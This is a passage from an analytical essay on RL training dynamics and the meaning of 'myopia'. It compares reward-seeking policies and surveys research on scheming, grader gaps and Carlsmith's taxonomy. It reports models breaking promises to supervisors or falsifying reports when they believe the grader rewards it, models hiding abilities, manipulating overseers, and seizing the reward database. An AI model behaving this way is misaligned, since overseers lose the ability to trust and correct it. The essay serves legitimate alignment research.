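Simplicity probably favours one general motive over many situation-specific ones, since a single goal may take fewer parameters to store. It is less clear whether simplicity favours an episode-reward policy or a current-action policy. When there is only one final reward, both pursue "the score for this task", and a network that has learned only this concept may have no settled behaviour for cases where the score for the episode and the score for the current action differ. To behave consistently in those cases, an episode-reward policy needs some representation of which actions share a reward, while a current-action policy needs some representation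 of how training assigns credit, and neither is obviously simpler.

Pretraining seems to be the best reason to expect episode-reward motives when other motives would earn the same reward. Human writing contains many people trying to pass an exam or win a match, and very few who want only the credit due to their present move, so a model that draws on it will more naturally aim to succeed at the whole task. But human writing also contains people who work carefully out of habit or because they want to help, so it supports other motives as well. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still has a substantial influence on current models and expect that influence to decline as companies do more reinforcement learning.

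Training may favour computations that reach a good action quickly. Habits do best because they skip the reasoning about reward. The current-action and episode-reward policies both have to estimate the same final score before they act, so neither is faster than the other.

A type of motive also has more chances to arise if many versions of it fit the training data. Mallen and Shlegeris apply this argument to scheming, since almost any long-term goal could lead a model to seek reward for the time being. Bundles of habits also have many versions, but there is roughly one current-action goal for each way of dividing behaviour into actions and one episode-reward goal for each way of drawing an episode's boundaries, so the argument gives little reason to expect one of these two goals over the other. The argument is also weak in general, because the number of goals a person can describe may be a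 poor guide to how many settings of a network's parameters produce each one.

Finally, a motive can fade if it goes unused in training. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward might become a plain reward-seeker, as the circuits for its original goal fall out of use. Something similar could happen to an episode-reward policy. If it never has to give up credit at one step for the sake of another, nothing maintains its tendency to do so. A current-action policy's tendency to refuse such a trade would also go unused, so a model could end up with no firm disposition either way.

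Habits, unlike either general motive, may not cover a new task. When a model knows what would score well on a new task but has no habit of doing it, training strengthens whatever motive would lead the model to act on that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this to favour general motives over time, unless developers use so few kinds of reward that a separate drive for each is enough.

### How a small lead can grow

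The Bayesian comparison suggests that two equally fit motives stay in the same ratio. Suppose a model starts training with an immediate-reward motive in 85% of attempts, a current-action motive in 10% and an episode-reward motive in 5%. In the two-step task, the immediate-reward motive chooses TAKE and earns 1, while the other two choose PREPARE and earn 3, so the average reward is 1.3. If an update multiplied each motive's share by its reward divided by the average, the current-action motive would rise to 23% and the episode-reward motive to about 12%. After many updates, their shares would approach two-thirds and one-third, the same two-to-one ratio as at the start.

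Policy gradient training can behave differently. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, treats the choice among motives as a softmax with a separate logit for each. The gradient on a logit is the motive's share times its advantage. The current-action and episode-reward motives have the same advantage, but the current-action motive has twice the share, so its logit rises twice as fast. Geodesic proves that when exact gradients change the policy smoothly, the ratio between two equally good options always grows in favour of the one that started ahead. With the shares above, by the time the immediate-reward motive has fallen to 1%, the current-action motive has about 95% and the episode-reward motive about 4%, so the ratio between them has grown from two to one to more than twenty to one.

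Chance can also create a lead. Geodesic also simulated training in which each update used a limited number of attempts and the two best options started level. The runs produced different results, depending on which option the policy happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller updates made the results vary less.

These results depend on each motive having its own logit, whereas motives in a real network share parameters, and Geodesic presents the models only as illustrations. It also cites some evidence from language models, which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned to act on a mixture of motives before reinforcement learning. The later training produced similar dynamics and affected behaviour outside the training tasks. The experimenters introduced the motives deliberately, so it remains unclear how often such mixtures arise on their own.

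A motive can also spread because it accompanies something that training does reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off a model's output, it is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures the trait in an output, T is the trait's average level, and ω is the factor by which an update changes that output's probability. The trait becomes more common if outputs that have it tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait caused the gain.

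To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right, not on whether it followed the suggestion. They then measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model on 512 other questions. Across three runs for each condition, the equation closely accounted for the change in the model's deference to suggestions.

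The horizon of a model's motives could hitchhike in the same way. If the model happened to be more careful when it thought about the whole task, training would strengthen that way of thinking along with the care. If it was more careful when it concentrated on getting the present turn right, training could strengthen a narrower motive. For traits inside the network, the full equation has a second term for changes in the trait that leave the output unchanged. Soubki and colleagues kept this term at zero in their experiments on internal traits by freezing the layers they measured. In ordinary training it may not be zero, so an update could change a model's motive without changing its words.

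The starting network may also make some traits much easier to shift than others. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) used measurements of models before reinforcement learning to predict whether their answers would at first get longer or shorter, and was right in all three settings. In one update, a few sensitive directions made up about 0.01% of the update's squared size but had more than half as much effect on length as the rest. Length is far easier to measure than a motive, but the finding makes it more plausible that the starting network can determine traits that the reward favors neither way.

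### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models the competition between reward-seeking and learned habits. It classifies each attempt at a task by whether the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning, or relies on a "local" skill for that task without thinking about reward. Whichever approach scores better becomes more common, and the model gets better at each with practice.

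Let p be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking and Δ the amount by which they outscore the others. Under a standard equation for this kind of competition, p grows at the rate p(1 − p)Δ. If p starts at 1% and Δ stays at 0.2, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts after about 23 units of time. But the local skill improves in the meantime, and if it closes the gap early, reward-seeking stops growing while it is still rare. On a single task, reward-seeking therefore wins if it starts with a large enough advantage in skill, or if the model gets better at it quickly enough to overtake the habit.

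In the model, adding tasks speeds up the learning of reward-seeking more than the learning of habits, provided that practice on one task also helps on others. This is because reasoning about what a grader will reward is useful on almost any task, while a trick for sorting lists is not. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to win out over habits. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the required number of tasks against the starting probability is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required number of tasks by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, a hundredfold drop would require about nine times as many tasks.

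The relation also held in simulations where tasks varied in difficulty and similarity. It requires that reward-seeking gives an advantage in skill on average and transfers to new tasks at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that the two kinds of attempt don't share skills, which the essay calls "probably pretty unrealistic", and that either could eventually reach a perfect score. One commenter objected that learning a skill should carry a penalty. A general skill that replaced many local ones would then have a further advantage, but if reward-seeking needed all the local skills anyway, there would be little reason to learn it too. The essay proposes tests on language models with known skill gaps but does not report any.

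In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They verified it across different training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

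The March model and this prediction both concern how widely a strategy applies. A current-action motive applies as widely as an episode-reward motive, so neither the model nor the prediction distinguishes a short horizon from a long one. More varied tasks should therefore strengthen both motives at the expense of habits. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* made the related point that an AI system can plan ahead without treating the grader as something to influence, and can treat the grader that way without planning ahead.

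Task variety could still distinguish these motives if the tasks also varied in how training assigns credit. A current-action policy would earn more credit on tasks that scored each turn separately, as in the example with the notes. Adding tasks with one shared reward would never produce that difference, however varied the tasks were.

### Whose wishes a model follows

The best direct evidence on reward-seeking in a large model comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned the model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers written as though a claim about what the grader rewards were true. Stating the claim in a prompt would not have been reliable, because models may not believe it.

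If a model learns only that graders like list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and starts to use them, the reason is unclear, because it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using comprehensions minus the second copy's rate. If the rates were 70% and 40%, for example, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

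They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. On three coding style choices, the grader gap tended to grow over training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The late version's willingness to break the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task, and the early version's depended on this much less. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

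The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already had reason to know. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a mean grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three other copies, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps for each copy favoured the authority it had been trained to please.

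vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and did not find the same increase. However, Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, considers current models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He distinguishes this from reward hacking. If a model refrains from faking test results only because a grader might notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it. An agent that steers a boat in circles for points is hacking a reward it has no concept of.

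The experiment by Højmark and colleagues tests whose wishes a model follows, not how far ahead it looks. A model can include a list comprehension within one answer, and the grader's supposed preference applies to that same answer, so a current-action policy and an episode-reward policy would both include it. A large grader gap is therefore good evidence against a model that runs purely on fixed habits, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two policies.

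### An experiment that would separate the motives

The same method could separate the two motives if the grader's preferences put two steps in conflict. Researchers would first train a model on tasks with one shared reward and no discounting, where both motives earn the same reward. They would then stop updating the model and offer it a trade, losing 1 point on one action to raise the next action's score by 5. The model would have to believe that each action gets credit only for its own score. Fine-tuning on invented documents could give one copy this belief, while another copy learned that the two actions share credit for the sum of their scores.

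The trade should involve something useless to the user, such as an odd variable name, so that a wish to be helpful does not affect the choice. A third condition, in which the action loses 5 points and the next action gains only 1, would help identify a model that uses such names out of habit.

| What the model believes | Current-action policy | Episode-reward policy | Fixed habit of using the name |
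|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credit, lose 1 now and gain 5 next | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Shared credit, lose 1 now and gain 5 next | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Shared credit, lose 5 now and gain 1 next | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

Real models probably have mixed motives, so varying the later gain would be more informative than offering a single trade. If a model gives the next action's score a weight of w, it accepts a loss of 1 now when the later gain exceeds 1/w. A pure current-action policy has a weight of 0 and never accepts, while a pure episode-reward policy has a weight of 1 and accepts any gain above 1. A model that began to accept at a gain of 4 would have a weight of about a quarter. Placing both choices in one turn, then in separate turns, could also show what the model treats as a single action.

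Højmark and colleagues did not offer their models a trade of this kind, and Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers bases its case for current-action policies on reasoning about training algorithms. Krueger and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma, which does have the right structure, but they presented it during training with γ = 0. Their results therefore concern the behaviour that training taught rather than the motive a model had brought from tasks where both motives lead to the same behaviour.

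*No Reset* (2026) comes close to the training half of the experiment. Its agents worked through sequences of six tasks, and the reward for each task included a share of the average reward on later ones. A current-action policy would therefore help later tasks too, because helping earns credit. An informative test would offer the trade to these agents and to others trained only on each task's own reward. If the first group accepted worse terms even after learning that credit was now separate, the training would have taught them to value later tasks for their own sake. Each main training run took about 25,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips, but a small model and two-step tasks would be enough for a first attempt.

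A model with aims beyond the episode might refuse every trade in such a test, and so look like a current-action policy, if it expected developers to retrain or discard models that cared about later steps. This is plausible, since Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. Researchers would therefore need to check the model's reasoning as well as its choices, and compare its answers with those of models deliberately trained to have each motive.

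## Whether maximising a forecast of the future counts as myopia

When a current-action policy chooses PREPARE, it cares only about the credit for that action, but that credit includes what happens at the next step. Some researchers would call this policy myopic and others would not. They mostly agree about what it would do, but they disagree about the label because they use "myopic" for at least five different properties.

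### Five tests of myopia

The credit test is whether training updates each action only on its own score. Ngo and Shah used "myopia" in this sense in their exchange. Anyone who can read the training code can apply the test, but it doesn't show what goal the trained model has.

Hubinger prefers a test based on a Cartesian boundary, a line between an agent and the world that observations cross in one direction and actions in the other. Under this test, an agent is myopic if its goal is a function of its actions and not of what then happens in the world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a 2021 essay that sorts agents by what their goals are about, borrows an illustration from Paul Christiano. A person watching a chess machine might want it to castle because castling looks best, to keep the bishop, to win the game, or to earn respect for the research team by winning. Only the first of these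 wishes is about the move itself. The essay's purest example is "twitch-bot", which has no sensors and values only twitching.

Farquhar and colleagues use a control test, under which an agent isn't myopic if it can raise its score by influencing later states. They prove in Theorem 3.1 that an agent trained with MONA can't do this. Critics of Hubinger use a foresight test, under which a system that works out distant consequences isn't myopic, whatever it uses them for. Under a third test, the sacrifice test, an agent isn't myopic if it would accept a lower score now for a higher score later.

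*IID vs Myopia* generalises the sacrifice test. It assigns a weight to every pair of a decision and a reward. The weight is how much the reward is supposed to count in making the decision. Under "absolute myopia", the weight is 1 for the decision's own reward and 0 for all others. Under "episodic myopia", it is 1 for every reward in the decision's episode and 0 for the rest. The essay suggests calling the whole scheme myopic if a reward's weight depends on which decision it is paired with.

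By that standard, an episode-reward policy is myopic over a run of many episodes, because in each episode it gives no weight to the next one's rewards. A current-action policy under ordinary discounting is not myopic within an episode. It scales the remaining rewards differently but ranks its options the same way, as the comparison of G_0 with G_t showed. It becomes myopic when each action is scored separately, as in the example of the agent that wouldn't write notes for its next turn.

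### Pressing the button

*Open Problems with Myopia* turns the sacrifice test into an experiment with a button that gives +1 reward in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares about both episodes does not press it, because pressing would lose it 9 overall.

A policy that maximises episode reward presses the button as readily as one that maximises immediate reward, because the −10 comes in the next episode. The two can be told apart within an episode only if the −10 comes at the next step, and it then matters which action training assigns the −10 to.

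| Where the −10 falls | Immediate-reward | Current-action | Approval-seeking | Episode-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next episode | Presses | Presses | Depends on the forecast | Presses |
| Next step, charged to both actions (γ = 1) | Presses | Refrains | Depends on the forecast | Refrains |
| Next step, charged only to the later action | Presses | Presses | Depends on the forecast | Refrains |

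When both actions share the loss, pressing gives the current-action policy a return of 1 − 10γ. This is −9 at γ = 1, and the policy would press only if γ were below 0.1. The approval-seeking policy's choice depends on the overseer's forecast in every row. If the overseer foresees the −10 and adds it to the immediate reward, pressing scores −9 and the policy refrains. Refraining gives it the better score right away, so it sacrifices nothing by doing so.

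An agent that wants only its own present reward can also refrain if it knows that agents in successive episodes reason alike. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor refrained too, so it expects a reward of 0. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9. It therefore expects 9 more points in the present episode from refraining, even though its choice cannot cause its predecessor to act differently.

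Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Xu and Hubinger describe two players in a prisoner's dilemma who each care only about the present round. They earn 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. If there is an even chance that their actions will be swapped, each player can expect (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 whenever the two choose differently. Cooperating then earns an expected 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector. Both players should therefore cooperate, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they care about each other or about later rounds.

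Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would rule out such reasoning. An agent that followed it would defect against copies of itself, would never wonder which of several agents it might be, and would never turn itself into an agent that reasons otherwise. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, meets some of these requirements but fails the last, because an agent that follows it could gain by rewriting itself to make the deals it currently refuses. One commenter on the essay expects policy gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents to defect against copies of themselves anyway, if they meet enough similar situations in training, but is less confident about an agent that suspects it is in a simulation run by a later AI.

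### A one-step goal for any behaviour

Myopia does not guarantee that an agent is safe. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button" and behave just like the far-sighted agents they hoped to exclude.

The same method can reproduce any policy. Suppose a myopic agent earns 1 point at each step if it chooses the action the policy would choose in that situation, and 0 points otherwise. By maximising only the current step's points, it acts exactly as the policy does, even if the policy spends months preparing to seize power. The agent's goal also passes the boundary test, because it concerns only its own output.

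The approval-to-reward conversion works in the opposite direction, by rewriting a one-step score as a reward for a long-horizon learner. Together, the two constructions mean that a record of an agent's choices can never prove whether it is myopic. But some explanations of the record will be much simpler than others, which is roughly how Xu and Hubinger answer their own objection. They consider a goal such as "do well at gradient descent", which a myopic agent could pursue by behaving well in training. They think this goal is more complicated than most objectives developers would train for, and they don't expect a series of small improvements in training performance to lead to it. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the agent having a simple goal rather than on its being myopic.

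### The exchange of November 2021

The fullest argument over the word "myopia" took place in an online discussion. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, which Hubinger posted as evhub (2021), proposed a plan for making AI systems safe while keeping current methods of building them. The first step was to describe a natural class of myopic agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive anyone.

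His usual example is an agent that imitates HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH would need far too many copies to run, but a model could try to produce the answer HCH would give. The model's goal would then be to match an output, which satisfies the boundary test.

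Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, compared this step to belling the cat, and the rest of the plan to describing what to do once the bell is on. He argued that an AI powerful enough to make a difference would have to do something like design tiny machines whose effects unfold over hours and days. In his view, producing such a design is far-sighted work, whether or not the parts that do it look myopic from the inside. Another commenter, johnswentworth, took this to mean that some problems inherently involve long time horizons and that a myopic solver can't solve them.

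Hubinger agreed that such problems exist but thought a myopic agent could solve them. The agent would think about distant consequences as much as the task required, using the same prediction and search as any other optimiser, but only to work out which answer to give.

The commenter dxu, arguing from a model of Yudkowsky's view, then asked in what sense this optimiser was still myopic. Hubinger replied that it was myopic in the sense of being non-deceptive, "which is the only sense that we actually care about".

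It is fairer to read this answer as naming the benefit Hubinger expected from myopia than as defining it, since he had a separate definition in the boundary test. If "myopic" just meant "non-deceptive", the plan would be circular, because nobody could use an agent's myopia to predict that it won't deceive. To support his expectation, Hubinger cited a proof by Alex Turner that the general tendency of goals to favour gaining power disappears when goals are defined over actions and observations rather than states of the world. He accepted that other conditions were needed too, including that the agent must not build other agents that lack its restrictions, and that it must keep the same idea of what counts as its action whatever else it learns.

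dxu pressed the point about deception. If the process being imitated would deceive people in some circumstances, then a faithful imitation will deceive them too. If the imitation is too rough to reproduce the deception, it is probably also too rough to reproduce the planning that made the process worth imitating. Hubinger called the first half "obviously true" and said that the solution is to imitate something that isn't deceptive.

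Edouard Harris restated the dispute with a character called Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. If we could simulate Bob's brain at a million times normal speed, he would have a million years to think in a single year and might well work out how to make AI safe. We can't simulate his brain, so we train a model to reproduce his actions. On Harris's account, myopia matters here only because it keeps training from adding new reasons for deception. The trained model is still a full long-term planner and is as dangerous as Bob would be with the same power.

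This moves the danger into whatever is being imitated, which is the objection johnswentworth expected Yudkowsky to make to HCH. Yudkowsky was more worried about the copying, because he expected the imitations of Bob to be imperfect and to kill everyone if they were scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that this was a fair reply to Harris's version. He thought a model that merely behaves like Bob has probably learned some other goal that happens to produce similar behaviour, and he wanted a model whose goal was to imitate Bob.

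That distinction can affect behaviour. In the discussion of Ngo's argument, a critic said that myopically imitating a far-sighted learner is no different from being one. Hubinger replied with the example of a learner that has an odd habit that doesn't help it. A model that imitates the learner would copy the habit, while a model that pursues the learner's reward would drop it.

Using forecasts similarly shifts the danger to whoever or whatever supplies them, as the loan experiment with MONA showed. The objection is therefore right about where the danger lies, but it goes too far if it means that nothing has been gained, since people may have better reason to trust an overseer than a newly trained model. johnswentworth made a similar point about imitation, arguing that an AI that imitates human researchers is roughly as safe as they are, provided it imitates them accurately and does the kind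 of research they would really do.

Two other commenters tried to identify the remaining disagreement. Steven Byrnes guessed that Hubinger meant only deception aimed at the model's own training. A model that imitates each step of a person's planning would be far-sighted about the person's world but myopic about gradient descent. TekhneMakre distinguished myopia in a system's training, objective, behaviour, thought and values, and argued that these tend to fail together. A system that has to bring about distant results will normally learn to think about them, one that thinks about them will normally come to want some of them, and one that wants them will almost certainly deceive. Hubinger accepted that a system that understands long-term consequences might come to value them by default, but denied that it has to.

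I think TekhneMakre makes the better prediction about ordinary training, though Hubinger is right about the logic. It is logically possible for an approval-seeking policy to foresee what PREPARE will bring and still follow its overseer's lower forecast, but the exchange gives little reason to expect training to produce such a policy.

### Four policies under five tests

In the table, "passes" means that the policy counts as myopic. The credit column describes the training most likely to favour each policy.

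| Policy | Credit | Boundary | Control | Foresight | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-reward | Passes | Disputed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Current-action | Usually fails | Fails | Depends on the critic | Depends on who forecasts | Disputed |
| Approval-seeking | Passes | Disputed | Passes if the overseer ignores outcomes | Usually fails | Passes |
| Episode-reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails within an episode |

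Even the immediate-reward policy doesn't clearly pass the boundary test. Its goal covers only the present step, but the reward usually depends on the action's effects on the world. It passes only if the reward is a fixed function of the output, such as a formula applied to the text. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* warns that agents that choose actions by their consequences are unsafe even with a short time horizon, because they would take over the world if they could do it fast enough.

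The approval-seeking policy raises a similar problem. Hubinger treats approval as a judgement of the action, so he thinks an agent that seeks it would not, for example, try to acquire more computing power. But real approval comes from a person, so an agent that seeks it cares about an event on the far side of the boundary. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that an agent could raise its score by altering the overseer's brain chemistry, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a hypothetical agent that persuades the overseer it is conscious and deserves reward.

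One possible fix is to have the agent follow whichever decision rule the overseer would rate most highly on inspection. The agent would then have no direct reason to tamper with the overseer, since a rule that openly involved manipulation would get a low rating, but it might choose a rule that only looked safe. In a related design, the agent tries to match HCH's answers on the questions people are likely to ask. People ask harder questions of a system that answers hard questions well, so the agent might score better by hiding its abilities so that people ask it easy ones.

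Whether the current-action policy passes the control test depends on how training calculates credit. Consider the version of the two-step task in which PREPARE is followed by a choice between USE and WASTE, and suppose the critic has learned to predict 3 after PREPARE. If λ is 1, the credit for PREPARE depends on the actual outcome, which is 3 after USE and 0 after WASTE, so the policy has an incentive at the first step to make sure that USE follows. If λ is 0, the credit for PREPARE depends on the critic's estimate of the next state, and is the same whichever choice follows. The policy then has no incentive at the first step to influence the second choice, though it does have an incentive to raise the critic's estimate of the next state.

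This λ = 0 case also shows a weakness in the control test. Once a critic has learned that some state usually leads to a successful hack, it gives that state a high value, and training reinforces the action that leads there. Multi-step hacks can therefore develop even though no action is reinforced for its effect on states beyond the next one.

The result of the sacrifice test depends on what "score" means. When the current-action policy chooses PREPARE, it sacrifices immediate reward, giving up 1 now for 3 later, but it doesn't sacrifice credit, since it chooses a credit of 3 over 1. Defining the score as whatever the policy wants doesn't settle the matter, because then an episode-reward policy never makes a sacrifice either. The credit that training assigns to the present action is a better standard because it doesn't depend on the policy's motives. By that standard, the current-action policy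 passes the test and the episode-reward policy fails, as the example with the notes showed.

### Who makes the forecast

The foresight test gives different results for two current-action policies that make identical choices. One is given the value of each action, so it only has to compare 3 with 1. The other works out those values itself, so it needs a model of the environment and of its own later behaviour, which it would also need to pursue a long-term goal.

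The difference matters because developers can inspect, correct or withdraw a forecast that comes from outside the policy. If they changed the value supplied for PREPARE from 3 to 0.5, a policy that relied on it would switch to TAKE. A policy that made its own forecast would keep choosing PREPARE as long as it expected PREPARE to earn more credit.

With language models, the forecast usually comes from outside the policy only during training. The critic scores an action after the policy has chosen it, and developers don't normally deploy the critic with the model. A deployed current-action policy must therefore have learned the foresight itself, either as habits that tend to bring high returns or as an ability to predict returns on new tasks. Habits would let it pass the foresight test on familiar tasks, but it could do well on an unfamiliar long task only by looking ahead.

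An approval-seeking policy is an intermediate case because the overseer's forecast also comes after the action, so the policy has to predict that forecast to choose well. On simple tasks, it could learn the overseer's tastes without understanding the reasons for them. If the overseer judges a complicated plan carefully, the policy will probably have to follow the same reasoning, and may learn to forecast further ahead than the overseer does. It would then have two forecasts, its own and the one it expects from the overseer, and act only on the second. Hubinger's case for myopia depends on the policy continuing to act this way as it becomes more capable and trains further.

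### Where these policies fall in Carlsmith's classification

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith classifies trained models by their goals. Some models understand how they are being trained and aim to score well. If they want this for its own sake, Carlsmith calls them "terminal training-gamers" or "reward-on-the-episode seekers". If they want it as a way for AI systems to gain power later, he calls them "schemers". Models that don't aim at the score are "training saints" if they pursue what training rewards, and "misgeneralized non-training-gamers" if they pursue something else that correlated with it during training.

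The episode-reward policy is a terminal training-gamer by definition. The current-action policy is one too, since Carlsmith includes models that value any part of the reward process and mentions trying to get one's current behaviour reinforced. But the label "reward-on-the-episode" doesn't fit the current-action policy, because it would give up a higher episode total if its present action lost credit. Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers treats it as a separate type for that reason, and calls it more myopic only "with respect to RL timesteps". An immediate-reward policy that understands its training is a terminal training-gamer with an even narrower aim.

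Training on an overseer's forecasts could produce models in several of these classes. A model whose goal is the high rating is a terminal training-gamer. One whose goal is to take the kind of action the overseer is trying to encourage is closer to a training saint. Carlsmith also considers a company that rewards a model immediately for actions that seem likely to raise profits years later. The model might learn to aim at pleasing its assessors or at raising profits. If the assessors are good enough, aiming at profits could score at least as well, because the model wouldn't spend effort thinking about its assessors.

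A model that wants the company's future profits has a goal that extends beyond the episode, even though every update it received was based on a short-term score. Carlsmith thinks such a model could become a schemer. He also worries that forecasts are an imprecise training signal. An assessor may see that an action will help the company over three years but not whether it will also do serious harm to others, so training could instil a different long-term goal from the one intended.

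Carlsmith regards terminal training-gamers as less dangerous than schemers partly because they care about nothing after the episode ends. If a takeover would need at least six months and the episode is shorter, such a model has no reason to help with one. It would report another AI's plans if doing so brought enough reward before the episode ended. Classing the current-action policy as a terminal training-gamer doesn't shorten the period it cares about. If an action's credit includes everything up to the end of a six-month episode, a policy that cares only about that credit still cares about the next six months. Its indifference to the credit its later actions receive doesn't make any single action less ambitious.

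The class also affects how developers might catch such a model. Carlsmith suggests "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model high reward for bad behaviour to see whether it accepts. An episode-reward policy should accept whenever the reward arrives before the episode ends. For a current-action policy, the reward would also have to count towards the bad action itself. If a test rewarded a later action instead, the policy could refuse only because the bad action earned it nothing, and developers could mistake the refusal for good behaviour.

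Even a goal about a single action can have an unlimited horizon. Carlsmith describes a model whose goal is that the number recorded as its reward is never edited. A current-action policy might develop the same goal for the credit given to its latest action. Although the goal would concern no other action, past or future, it would give the policy a reason to gain control of the database that stores the credit and keep it indefinitely.
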